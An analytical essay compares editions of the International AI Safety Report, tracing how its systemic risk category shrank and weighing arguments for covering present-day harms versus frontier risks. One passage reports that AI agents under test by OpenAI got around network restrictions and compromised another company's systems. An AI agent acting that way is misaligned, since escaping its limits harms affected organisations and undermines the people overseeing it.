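# Boundaries and omissions of the International AI Safety Report's systemic risk category

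## The report and its systemic risk category

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which means models and systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they bring, and how developers and governments might manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report.

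The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic risks" to mean those that come from the spread of general-purpose AI across society and the economy, rather than from a particular attacker or a faulty system. The first full edition, published in January 2025, included six subjects in this category, ranging from labour markets to copyright. The February 2026 edition included two, labour markets and a new subject, human autonomy.

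### Mandate, writers and reviewers

Governments commissioned the report at the first international AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, they emphasised that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", meaning risks from the most capable systems, such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. They also acknowledged wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the declaration can be cited in support of either a narrow or a broad survey.

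*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim version by 75 experts, appeared about six months later for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), involved 96 experts and appeared in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It covers evidence from before 5 December 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, with guidance from over 100 experts. Two shorter Key Updates came out between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Because the Key Updates address particular topics and are not full surveys, the comparison below covers only the interim report and the two full editions.

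In 2026 a team of more than 30 people wrote the text, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

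Bengio deliberately took no input from companies for the interim version, to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited their input for the full edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list, which has 29 countries plus the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

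Panel members who still disagreed with the interim text could add their views at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, did so, and found the tone too negative. Seoighe also asked that later editions assess effects on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and that they cover human rights assessments, whose absence Seoighe considered a significant omission. Neither full edition's contents page lists a section for differing views.

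No edition of the International AI Safety Report recommends policies. The report aims to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma, in which acting early on weak evidence may lead to useless or harmful measures, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues add that including a risk does not mean that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action. By the same reasoning, omitting a risk need not mean that they think it is small.

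### How the categories divide the risks

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example by cloning a relative's voice to extract money, attacking computer systems or seeking help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions occur when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways although its user means no harm, as when a chatbot invents a legal precedent. This category also includes loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks can arise even when nobody means harm and the system works as its maker intended, as when a translator loses work to AI.

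Bengio put risks that had already materialised and risks that might materialise within a few years into each of the three categories. A subject's place under "systemic" therefore doesn't show whether the harm is already occurring or only forecast.

The three categories also overlap, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, the section on manipulation falls under malicious use but includes harms they describe as unintentional, such as dependence on AI. Emotional dependence on chatbots then appears again under systemic risks, in the section on human autonomy.

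### The definitions

The interim report included a systemic risk category but did not define it. The section on systemic risks opens with labour markets, and the glossary has no entry for the term. In the executive summary, Bengio linked the category to the widespread development and adoption of general-purpose AI. Elsewhere, the report uses the term more narrowly, in a sense closer to its use in finance, to describe several banks that rely on one model, make similar choices because of it, and become unstable together.

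In January 2025, Bengio defined systemic risks in a note at the head of the section, using a phrase from an earlier work: "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". The glossary definition is slightly broader because it also covers AI development. It gives labour market impacts, privacy infringements and environmental harms as examples.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues moved the definition to a footnote in the introduction, which refers to "risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" throughout society and the economy. Their glossary instead defines systemic risks by whether AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures", and it again includes development as well as deployment.

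The 2026 glossary and footnote wordings agree on whether most subjects count as systemic risks, but they differ on anything that happens before deployment. For example, two developers might cut short their safety tests because each fears the other will release first. This case fits the glossary wording because AI development has changed organisational practices, but it is hard to fit under the footnote because nobody has deployed anything yet. The report discusses this kind of competition in its chapter on risk management, not under systemic risks.

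Both full editions distinguish their use of "systemic risk" from the one in European law. A footnote in the 2026 edition reads, "Note that the EU AI Act uses the term differently". The Act defines systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose AI models. Bengio explained in 2025 that the EU applies the term to models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as the computing power used to train them and their number of users. The report uses it for risks that arise from the widespread use of such models, rather than risks attached to a powerful model itself.

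### The contents by edition

The interim report covered the same six systemic subjects as the January 2025 report, in the same order and under nearly the same names. The only substantive change in the headings was from "global AI divide" to "global AI R&D divide". The table below gives each subject's length in pages, counted from the page where its section starts to the page where the next one starts.

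| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, whole category | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| Malfunctions, whole category | 7 | 22 | 13 |
| – Bias | 2 | 8 | no section |
| Systemic risks, whole category | 9 | 39 | 12 |
| – Labour markets | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| – Global AI (R&D) divide | 1 | 4 | no section |
| – Market concentration and single points of failure | 1 | 5 | no section |
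| – Environment | 1 | 11 | no section |
| – Privacy | 1 | 5 | no section |
| – Copyright | 2 | 5 | no section |
| – Human autonomy | no section | no section | 7 |
| All three categories | 22 | 87 | 51 |

The six subjects of 2025 were varied. On labour markets, Bengio cited an estimate that existing AI systems could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, and reported that economists disagree on how far new jobs would make up for lost ones. The R&D divide is the concentration of AI research and development in a few Western countries and China, which can leave the rest of the world dependent on them. The United States alone produced 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. Bengio paired market concentration, in which a few companies dominate the market, with single points of failure, which are shared components whose faults disrupt everything that depends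 on them. If banks and hospitals all run on the same few systems, one bug can hit them all at once.

The environmental section covered the energy, water and raw materials used by AI's computing infrastructure. On privacy, Bengio described how models can leak personal information from their training data or from what users type in, and how people can use AI to infer sensitive facts about others. Researchers had not found evidence of widespread privacy violations. The copyright section covered the use of creative work to train models and the legal disputes over it. It also described how the unsettled law was leading companies to disclose less about their training data, which made it harder for outsiders to do safety research.

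In 2026 Bengio and colleagues kept the 60% and 40% estimates in the labour section and added studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment. They also added studies that found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

The new section on human autonomy is about people's ability to form their own goals and act on them. It cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI support, and experiments on people's tendency to trust automated output too readily. It also describes mixed findings on "AI companions", chatbots for emotionally engaging conversation, some of which have tens of millions of users. Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals. The report raises the possibility that such losses could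 add up across economic and political systems, but calls it highly speculative and says methods for measuring it are lacking.

Systemic risks took up 41% of the pages on all three categories in the interim report, 45% in January 2025 and 24% in February 2026. Malicious use rose from 30% to 51% between the two full editions without gaining a page, because the other two categories shrank. Page counts are a crude measure because layouts and figures differ between editions, so the shares are safer to compare than the totals. But layout cannot account for a drop of this size. The five systemic subjects that lost their sections had filled 30 pages in 2025, and bias had filled another 8. Those 38 pages slightly exceed the net fall of 36 pages across the three categories.

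The environmental section was the longest one dropped, at 11 pages, more than the privacy and copyright sections combined. It had also grown the fastest, from about a page in the interim report. In a closing note to that report, Bengio had promised more detail on AI's environmental impact and hoped for more on the AI divide. Both sections grew in the full edition, but a year later the report had no section on either subject.

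### Where the dropped subjects went

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. In a footnote, they say its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also dealt with "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". They chose this focus because uncertainty is high at the frontier and because they want to complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

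That footnote omits the R&D divide and market concentration, although their sections were also removed. Elsewhere, the 2026 text retains more on these two subjects than on the others that lost their sections.

The 2026 report moves single points of failure to section 3.1, on the technical and institutional challenges of managing risk. The argument is much the same as in 2025. A small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. Bengio and colleagues add that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Dependence on a few systems, which the 2025 report treated as a risk in its own right, is now one of ten challenges that make other risks harder to manage.

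Section 3.1 also covers competition between developers, under market failures. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Competition was never in the systemic category, so it is not one of the subjects that left it. Bengio treated it in 2024 as a "cross-cutting" factor that makes several risks worse, and in January 2025 as one of the societal obstacles to risk management.

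The labour section still covers inequality between countries, as it did in both earlier texts. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's effect on economic growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and they note that cheap automation at home gives firms less reason to send service work abroad. The separate treatment of who gets to build AI is gone, though a chart in section 3.1 shows that 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

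The subjects that the footnote does list are discussed less, mostly as factors in other arguments and not as harms. Energy use comes up in the chapter on capabilities, in a discussion of whether an electricity shortage will slow the training of larger models. According to the report, it probably won't before 2030, even though the largest training runs may by then need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Copyright comes up in a passage on secrecy in section 3.1, because companies that don't disclose their training data may be hiding their use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. Privacy comes up as a drawback of a safeguard, since logging what AI systems produce would help to identify fakes but would also mean keeping records of users' conversations. The 2026 glossary still has entries for both copyright and privacy.

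Bias was always classed under malfunctions, a category in all three texts, and never under systemic risks. The 2025 report has an eight-page section on bias, covering outputs that disadvantage people by race, gender, culture, age, disability or political opinion. The same change of scope removed that section without shrinking the systemic risk category.

The report has never had a separate heading for concentration of power, in which a small group gains political, economic or military control that others can no longer check. Bengio came close in the interim report's section on market concentration, where he warned that a few companies or governments might use general-purpose AI for manipulation and control. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, lists concentration of power with labour markets and human autonomy among the wider impacts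 that the edition reviews. Of these three, only labour markets and human autonomy have sections under systemic risks.

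## The case for including present-day harms

Some researchers argue that AI safety should include the harms of present systems, such as biased outputs, privacy violations, disputed use of creative work and the environmental costs of computing. The case for including them in the International AI Safety Report rests on the premises that researchers have already documented these harms, that they fall on identifiable people, that they come from the same companies and data practices as the risks that may follow, and that officials neglect them once governments define "safety" without them. These premises hold better for some subjects than for others. Bias was never in the systemic category, so the case concerns the scope of the whole report.

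### An argument from 2023 and its successors

Lazar and Nelson (2023) made an early version of the case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* a few months before the Bletchley summit. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They noted that the big AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Governments were also setting priorities, and the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models.

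Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research agenda was inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The abstract of *AI safety on whose terms?* presents this as the only way to limit "current and potential dangers of advanced AI", so they were not asking anyone to stop working on future risks. That November, Lazar helped to organise a workshop at Stanford that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Nature* went further in a 2023 editorial, quoted and answered in *Big bang, low bar*, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Following that advice would replace one narrow scope with another, and a broad report can be justified without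 it.

Bengio conceded part of Lazar and Nelson's point in the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Its chapter on risk management describes "risk" and "safety" as contentious concepts because they leave open whose safety is at stake, and calls for affected communities to help assess the risks.

More recently, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to show in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the broad view matches what safety researchers do. In November 2023, they searched two academic databases for papers that paired AI terms with "safe", "robust" or "align", and they followed citations from eleven influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest group included papers on superintelligent machines.

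Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three drawbacks in tying AI safety to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Doing so may exclude researchers who came to the field from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and give people who doubt the existential forecasts a reason to resist safety measures altogether.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's count depends on what they searched for and where. A search for "robust" will find a lot of work on robustness, and their review left out online forums such as LessWrong, a central venue for some safety researchers. The count also supports including some present-day subjects more than others. Privacy comes up under two of the eight headings, but none is about copyright or the environment. The drawbacks they describe are predictions, since they did not test whether the existential framing drives anyone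 away.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a more philosophical version of the case. It argues that it is arbitrary to treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to safety, and that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. Some lists of safety risks already include such harms. For example, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, has discrimination and privacy infringement among its risk categories.

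### Documented harms and identifiable people

The January 2025 edition covered all four subjects, so its evidence is a good test of the first two premises. The premises are easiest to support for bias. Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* quotes that edition on the "concrete harms" of bias, including unequal allocation of resources and systematic neglect of some groups. The people affected are also fairly easy to identify, because developers train most systems on data that over-represent English-speaking and Western cultures, and people outside those cultures are likely to get worse service.

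Environmental harm can be measured, but AI's share of it is hard to determine. According to Bengio, data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2023, and AI made up an estimated 10% to 30% of their workloads. If energy use is proportional to workload, AI of all kinds used between 0.1% and 0.45% of global electricity that year. Growth was the greater concern. Google's emissions rose 48% between 2019 and 2023, which the company attributed to data centres and the integration of AI into its products.

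The premise about identifiable people applies better to water use than to carbon emissions. Data centres and chip factories draw on local water supplies, whereas the damage from carbon emissions is spread over everyone. One Intel factory in Arizona consumed about 1.9 billion litres in 2023, though not all of its chips were for AI.

Developers are known to train language models on copyrighted work, but the harm is disputed. Researchers have found that common models memorise passages from the Harry Potter books. When the International AI Safety Report was written, American courts were still considering whether such training breaks the law. News publishers and artists fear that customers will take a summary or an imitation instead of the original.

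Privacy is the weakest of the four on this test. Researchers have extracted training data from models, and developers have trained models on personal details about people who never agreed to it, such as a friend described in someone's post. But as of early 2025, evidence of widespread violations was lacking, and no major vendor had disclosed a high-profile leak of user data. Some violations stay hidden for years, so the lack of reports is only weak reassurance. Even so, widespread privacy harm was then as much a forecast as some of the risks people call speculative.

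### Copyright, disclosure and outside research

The 2025 edition links copyright law to safety research done outside AI companies, so copyright matters even to readers who aren't concerned about authors' royalties. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, where a lot of the material is under copyright. The rules on using it differ between countries, and US courts were still deciding whether "fair use", an exception for certain unlicensed uses, covers AI training. A company that publishes its list of sources may give evidence to someone who wants to sue it, so companies disclose less. Outside researchers then find it harder to estimate how often a model will produce biased or private material, because they don't know what it was trained on.

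Bengio described a second effect, on access to data. Since the interim report of May 2024, more websites had put up barriers against the crawlers that AI developers use to copy content. Those barriers also stop academic researchers, web archives and small developers, while large companies can pay for licences or build better crawlers.

This is also the best evidence that different risks share a source. A single dataset scraped from the web can contain a copyrighted novel, someone's medical details and a lot of prejudiced text, and a model that memorises its training data can reproduce any of these. Some of the remedies are also the same. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, is a proposed fix for both copyright and privacy problems, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count it among AI safety methods. It often fails to remove the information completely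 and can damage the model's other abilities.

Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the industry's faith in ever larger models adds to their environmental harms, and that it also adds to safety hazards because nobody fully understands how such models work.

Unsettled copyright law does hinder safety research, but this doesn't show that copyright infringement is itself a safety risk. A report could cover the problem in a paragraph on company secrecy, much as the 2026 edition does, so the case for a full section on copyright has to rest on the harm to creators. The effect on safety research is also not an argument for either side in the lawsuits. A ruling for the companies would remove a reason for secrecy, while a ruling against them might give them more to hide.

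### Official attention

The United Kingdom is the clearest example of a government defining safety without present-day harms. On 14 February 2025, about two weeks after the first full edition appeared, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

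Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) points out that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on societal subjects, including how AI can reinforce bias in transport or emergency services. The government had not answered Meyer's question about who would monitor bias instead.

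Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that there were "well-established harms of AI related to bias, discrimination and privacy" and that the change risked leaving many of them unaddressed. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* carried a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed to be understood. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the renaming "disappointing".

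So changing a definition can take a subject out of an official remit. But talk of future catastrophes probably didn't cause this change. The government moved the institute towards crime and national security, and Meyer thought it no longer seemed to be looking at loss of control either. We can also learn little about the International AI Safety Report from this episode, although the institute helps to run the report's secretariat. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition after "extensive consultation", and nothing published connects that decision to the institute's renaming.

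A government can also define safety broadly. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, observed that even this speech tied policymaking to "safe AI". The title suggests a worry that the word "safety" is itself a trap, and anyone who shares that worry may see little gain in adding bias to a safety report.

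### Published judgements of the report

AI-ethics researchers and organisations have published very little about which risks the International AI Safety Report should list. Their fullest review of the report is a policy brief by Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, which appeared a week after the January 2025 edition.

Dobbe found the main conclusions "quite comprehensive and informative" and thought the scope reflected a concern with wider planetary crises. But Dobbe objected that Bengio's team presented the list of risks without asking how complete it was or explaining how they had chosen it. Dobbe did not go through the individual risks or name any to add or remove.

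Most of Dobbe's criticism is about the meaning of safety. The 2025 glossary defines the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe, who draws on the engineering discipline of system safety, argues that this describes the reliability of a component, whereas safety is a property of the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures. Pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because their training and real-time measurements make up for the errors. But a facial recognition system can be highly accurate and still help someone persecute a minority. This argument supports covering discrimination and privacy, since both depend heavily on who uses a system and on whom, but it is a weaker reason to cover copyright.

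Other organisations commented on related subjects. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) is about the British institute and the use of AI in defence, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's remarks quoted above are also about the institute's renaming. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted that the new edition "only touches on" discrimination, but this was a news story, not an assessment from the field.

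Several likely critics helped produce the report. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed drafts of both full editions. Nelson was a senior adviser to both, Kasirzadeh joined the writing group for the second, and Bengio and colleagues list Dobbe among that edition's informal reviewers. None of this shows that they approved of the scope. The UK government says the writers included feedback on the 2025 edition "where needed", so a reviewer may have asked for a section on bias and been turned down. The shortage of public criticism is not evidence of agreement or indifference either.

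### The dilution objection

The main objection to a broad report is that it draws attention away from severe risks. Ministers and their advisers have limited time, and a report that puts copyright and engineered pathogens under headings of the same size doesn't help them decide which to worry about. In the January 2025 report, bias, privacy, copyright and the environment filled 29 of the 87 pages on risks.

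One reply is that these subjects don't need much space. The interim report covered all four in about six pages, which would have added roughly 12% to the 51 pages on risks in the 2026 report. The narrower scope didn't lead to longer treatment of the severe risks either. The sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control went from 26 pages in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Their share of the risk pages did rise, from 30% to 43%, so the later edition is more focused on them. Page counts can't show whether the time saved went into improving the remaining sections.

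Another reply is that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Most of the evidence comes from research on the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

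The existential stories made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In one of the three experiments, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hinted at a distraction effect. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the larger experiment that followed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, likewise finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release (2025) that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

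These results weaken the dilution objection, but they don't refute it. Hoes and Gilardi's main finding concerns the effect of existential stories on worry about present harms, while the objection concerns the effect of attention to present harms on worry about existential risks. Their participants were also members of the public reading headlines. A government department is limited by its budget and remit, so its staff can't simply worry about more things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the literature, similarly says that the experiment leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

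If the total amount of attention isn't fixed, it's harder for defenders of a broad scope to complain that work on severe risks takes attention away from present harms. They can avoid this problem by limiting the complaint to official remits. A body whose remit excludes bias will not work on bias, however concerned the public is, whereas a report that includes bias can still cover pathogens in full. That seems right to the extent that the writers have the time and expertise for both.

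Some researchers reject the contrast between present harms and severe risks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until they fail. On this account, declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could polarise a society and end in catastrophe. If so, leaving out the smaller harms would omit one of the routes to a severe one. The argument is more plausible for jobs, bias and public trust than for copyright or data-centre water, and it describes a possible mechanism that has not yet been observed.

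## The case for covering only frontier risks

Bengio and colleagues gave three reasons for narrowing the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks". They argued that policymakers most need help where scientists know least, that the governments at Bletchley Park had singled out the risks of the most advanced systems, and that other bodies, above all a new United Nations panel, would assess AI's broader effects.

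### Where scientists know least

Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that the evidence dilemma "is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". Regulators who suspect that a hiring tool discriminates can test it, drawing on years of research about how to do so. They have much less to go on when considering whether next year's models will evade oversight, so a careful summary of the few relevant studies is more useful there.

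The team also changed its methods to suit uncertain questions. The 2026 edition includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration. These tools would have added little to a section on copyright, where the main open questions are for courts to decide.

Another argument for concentrating on frontier risks is that evidence about them probably goes out of date faster than evidence on bias or water use. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems. People stopped those agents, so the February judgement may still have been right, but within months it was an outdated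 guide to how agents behave in practice.

However, the 2026 edition doesn't select its subjects by how thin the evidence is. It says in its introduction that some of the risks it covers, such as harms from AI-generated media, "now have robust empirical evidence". Evidence of widespread privacy harm was still thin in the 2025 edition, yet the 2026 edition dropped that subject. If thin evidence were the test, there would be more reason to include a section on privacy than one on scams with cloned voices.

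The definition of emerging risks uses a different test, which is whether a risk arises at the frontier of AI capabilities. Much of the systemic risk category doesn't fit this test well. An AI companion needs to be fluent and attentive, which doesn't require the best available model. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, depends on the user as well as the system, and people can over-trust a weak system too. Effects on jobs lag behind the frontier because employers need time to reorganise work, so early figures mostly reflect models that were no longer the most advanced.

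Privacy is partly a frontier risk by the same test. Memorisation of training data is an old problem, but more capable models should be better at inferring sensitive facts about people. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a February 2026 session where Bengio was asked what had changed since the 2025 edition. He pointed to agents that work for long periods with access to credentials and the internet. Such agents can expose far more than a chatbot that only answers questions.

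The best reply is that a risk should count as "frontier" because of where it is heading, whichever model causes today's cases. Early job data are then worth covering because they are the first evidence of AI's economic effects, on which forecasts differ enormously. Conservative forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In a full-automation scenario at the other extreme, output rises roughly tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. The outcome depends largely on how capable the systems become and how fast firms adopt them. People will also probably check a system less often, and hand it more decisions, as it improves.

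This reply works well for labour markets and fairly well for automation bias. It is weaker for AI companions, since the evidence so far concerns existing products and doesn't show that the harm grows with capability. It helps explain why the report dropped copyright, because whether developers may train on protected work doesn't depend on a model's capability. Artists may lose more customers as imitations improve, but a section on labour markets could cover that.

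The reply doesn't explain why privacy and the environment were dropped, even though better models make it cheaper to watch large numbers of people and training larger models takes more electricity. Bengio and colleagues could add severity as a condition, since they say that the more uncertain risks "could be severe if they materialise", but mass surveillance would meet that condition too.

### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

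The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on behalf of 28 countries and the European Union. Its third paragraph lists matters that need attention, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. The governments call all of these "critically important" and say that addressing them is urgent.

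The fourth paragraph describes the risks of frontier AI from intentional misuse and from problems of control. The governments are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and call a deeper understanding of these risks "especially urgent". The 2026 edition quotes from this paragraph and adds that the declaration "also recognised" effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. This is accurate but milder than the declaration, which treats both groups of issues as urgent.

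The rest of the declaration supports the narrow reading. The governments' agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk" includes building a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks, and they resolve to support a research network on frontier AI safety. They welcome existing forums' efforts on human rights, bias and privacy. So their request for shared science mainly concerns frontier risks, although they place it within "a wider global approach" to understanding AI's effects on society.

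However, the declaration can't explain why the scope changed, because the same text was in force when Bengio included all six systemic subjects in 2025. It also gives little support to the two subjects in the 2026 category, jobs and human autonomy, since the frontier paragraph mentions neither. Employment appears earlier, with housing and education, among the areas of daily life where AI is already used and also poses risks. Human oversight, the subject closest to autonomy, is in the same list as privacy. A scope based strictly on the frontier paragraph would keep malicious use and malfunctions but remove systemic risks.

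Of the dropped subjects, the declaration supports a case for restoring privacy and bias, both of which it mentions, but hardly any for copyright or the environment. It doesn't mention copyright, and it mentions climate only as a field where AI might do good.

Even the word "frontier" is unclear. In November 2023, the governments defined frontier systems as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today" means that month, many ordinary chatbots of 2026 qualify, probably including those behind companion apps. If it means the date of reading, only a few systems do. Bengio and colleagues don't say which sense they use in their own definition, but the subjects they chose fit the first, broader sense better.

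### The UN Panel's preliminary report

When the 2026 edition named the UN's scientific panel as a complement, the panel had not yet published an assessment. The General Assembly had established it in August 2025, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report in July 2026, five months after the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues were therefore relying on the panel's mandate, and no one could check how well the two reports fit together until July.

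The UN Panel has 40 members from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses opportunities as well as risks and, like the International AI Safety Report, makes no policy recommendations. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Report's 2026 edition. Bengio's role at the head of both bodies should make it easier to divide the work, but it also makes the UN Panel less useful as an independent check on the Report.

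The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains:

- **AI science, advances and trajectories** covers how language models work, why they produce fluent text more easily than true text, and the shift towards agents.
- **Societal applications** is mostly about benefits in science, health, education and agriculture.
- **Economic implications** covers productivity, jobs and who captures the gains.
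- **Security, systems and environmental implications** puts cyberattacks, loss of control and energy use together.
- **Human rights, information and democracy** covers persuasion, deepfakes and surveillance.
- **Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety** covers neglected languages, AI companions and sexual abuse material.
- **Management, governance and reliability** asks whether existing rules and tests work.

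All of this takes about 39 pages before the references, so few subjects get more than a page or two. The table compares the UN Panel's coverage of seven disputed subjects with the 2026 edition's.

| Subject | UN Panel, July 2026 | Depth in the UN report | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Surveillance, mass data collection, intimate data gathered by AI companions | Several short passages | No section; a drawback of one safeguard |
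| Copyright | Legal clarity for investors; how the law might adapt | Two passing mentions | No section; a possible motive for company secrecy |
| Bias | Discrimination; poor performance in most languages | A few sentences on discrimination, more on languages | No section |
| Environment | Energy, water, emissions, minerals, electronic waste | Two short paragraphs without figures | No section; electricity as a limit on training |
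| Concentration of power | Market shares, location of computing power, risk of authoritarianism | A subsection with figures on markets, a few sentences on politics | No section; some material on dependence on a few models |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Related points on dependence and the erosion of shared truth | No treatment of the hypothesis itself | Raised under human autonomy as highly speculative |
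| Military competition | Outside the mandate | None | No section |

The division of labour works best for bias. The UN Panel reports that more than 7,000 languages are spoken worldwide and that developers optimise models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel also covers child safety in some detail, citing an estimate that people have manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes. It discusses racial and gender discrimination more briefly and mostly in general terms.

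On privacy, the Panel warns that AI has expanded the capacity for "population-scale monitoring" and that companion apps collect sensitive data by encouraging intimacy. It gives only a clause to whether models memorise personal data and accidentally leak it, which was a large part of the 2025 edition's section. The coverage is thin and mostly about governments and companies watching people.

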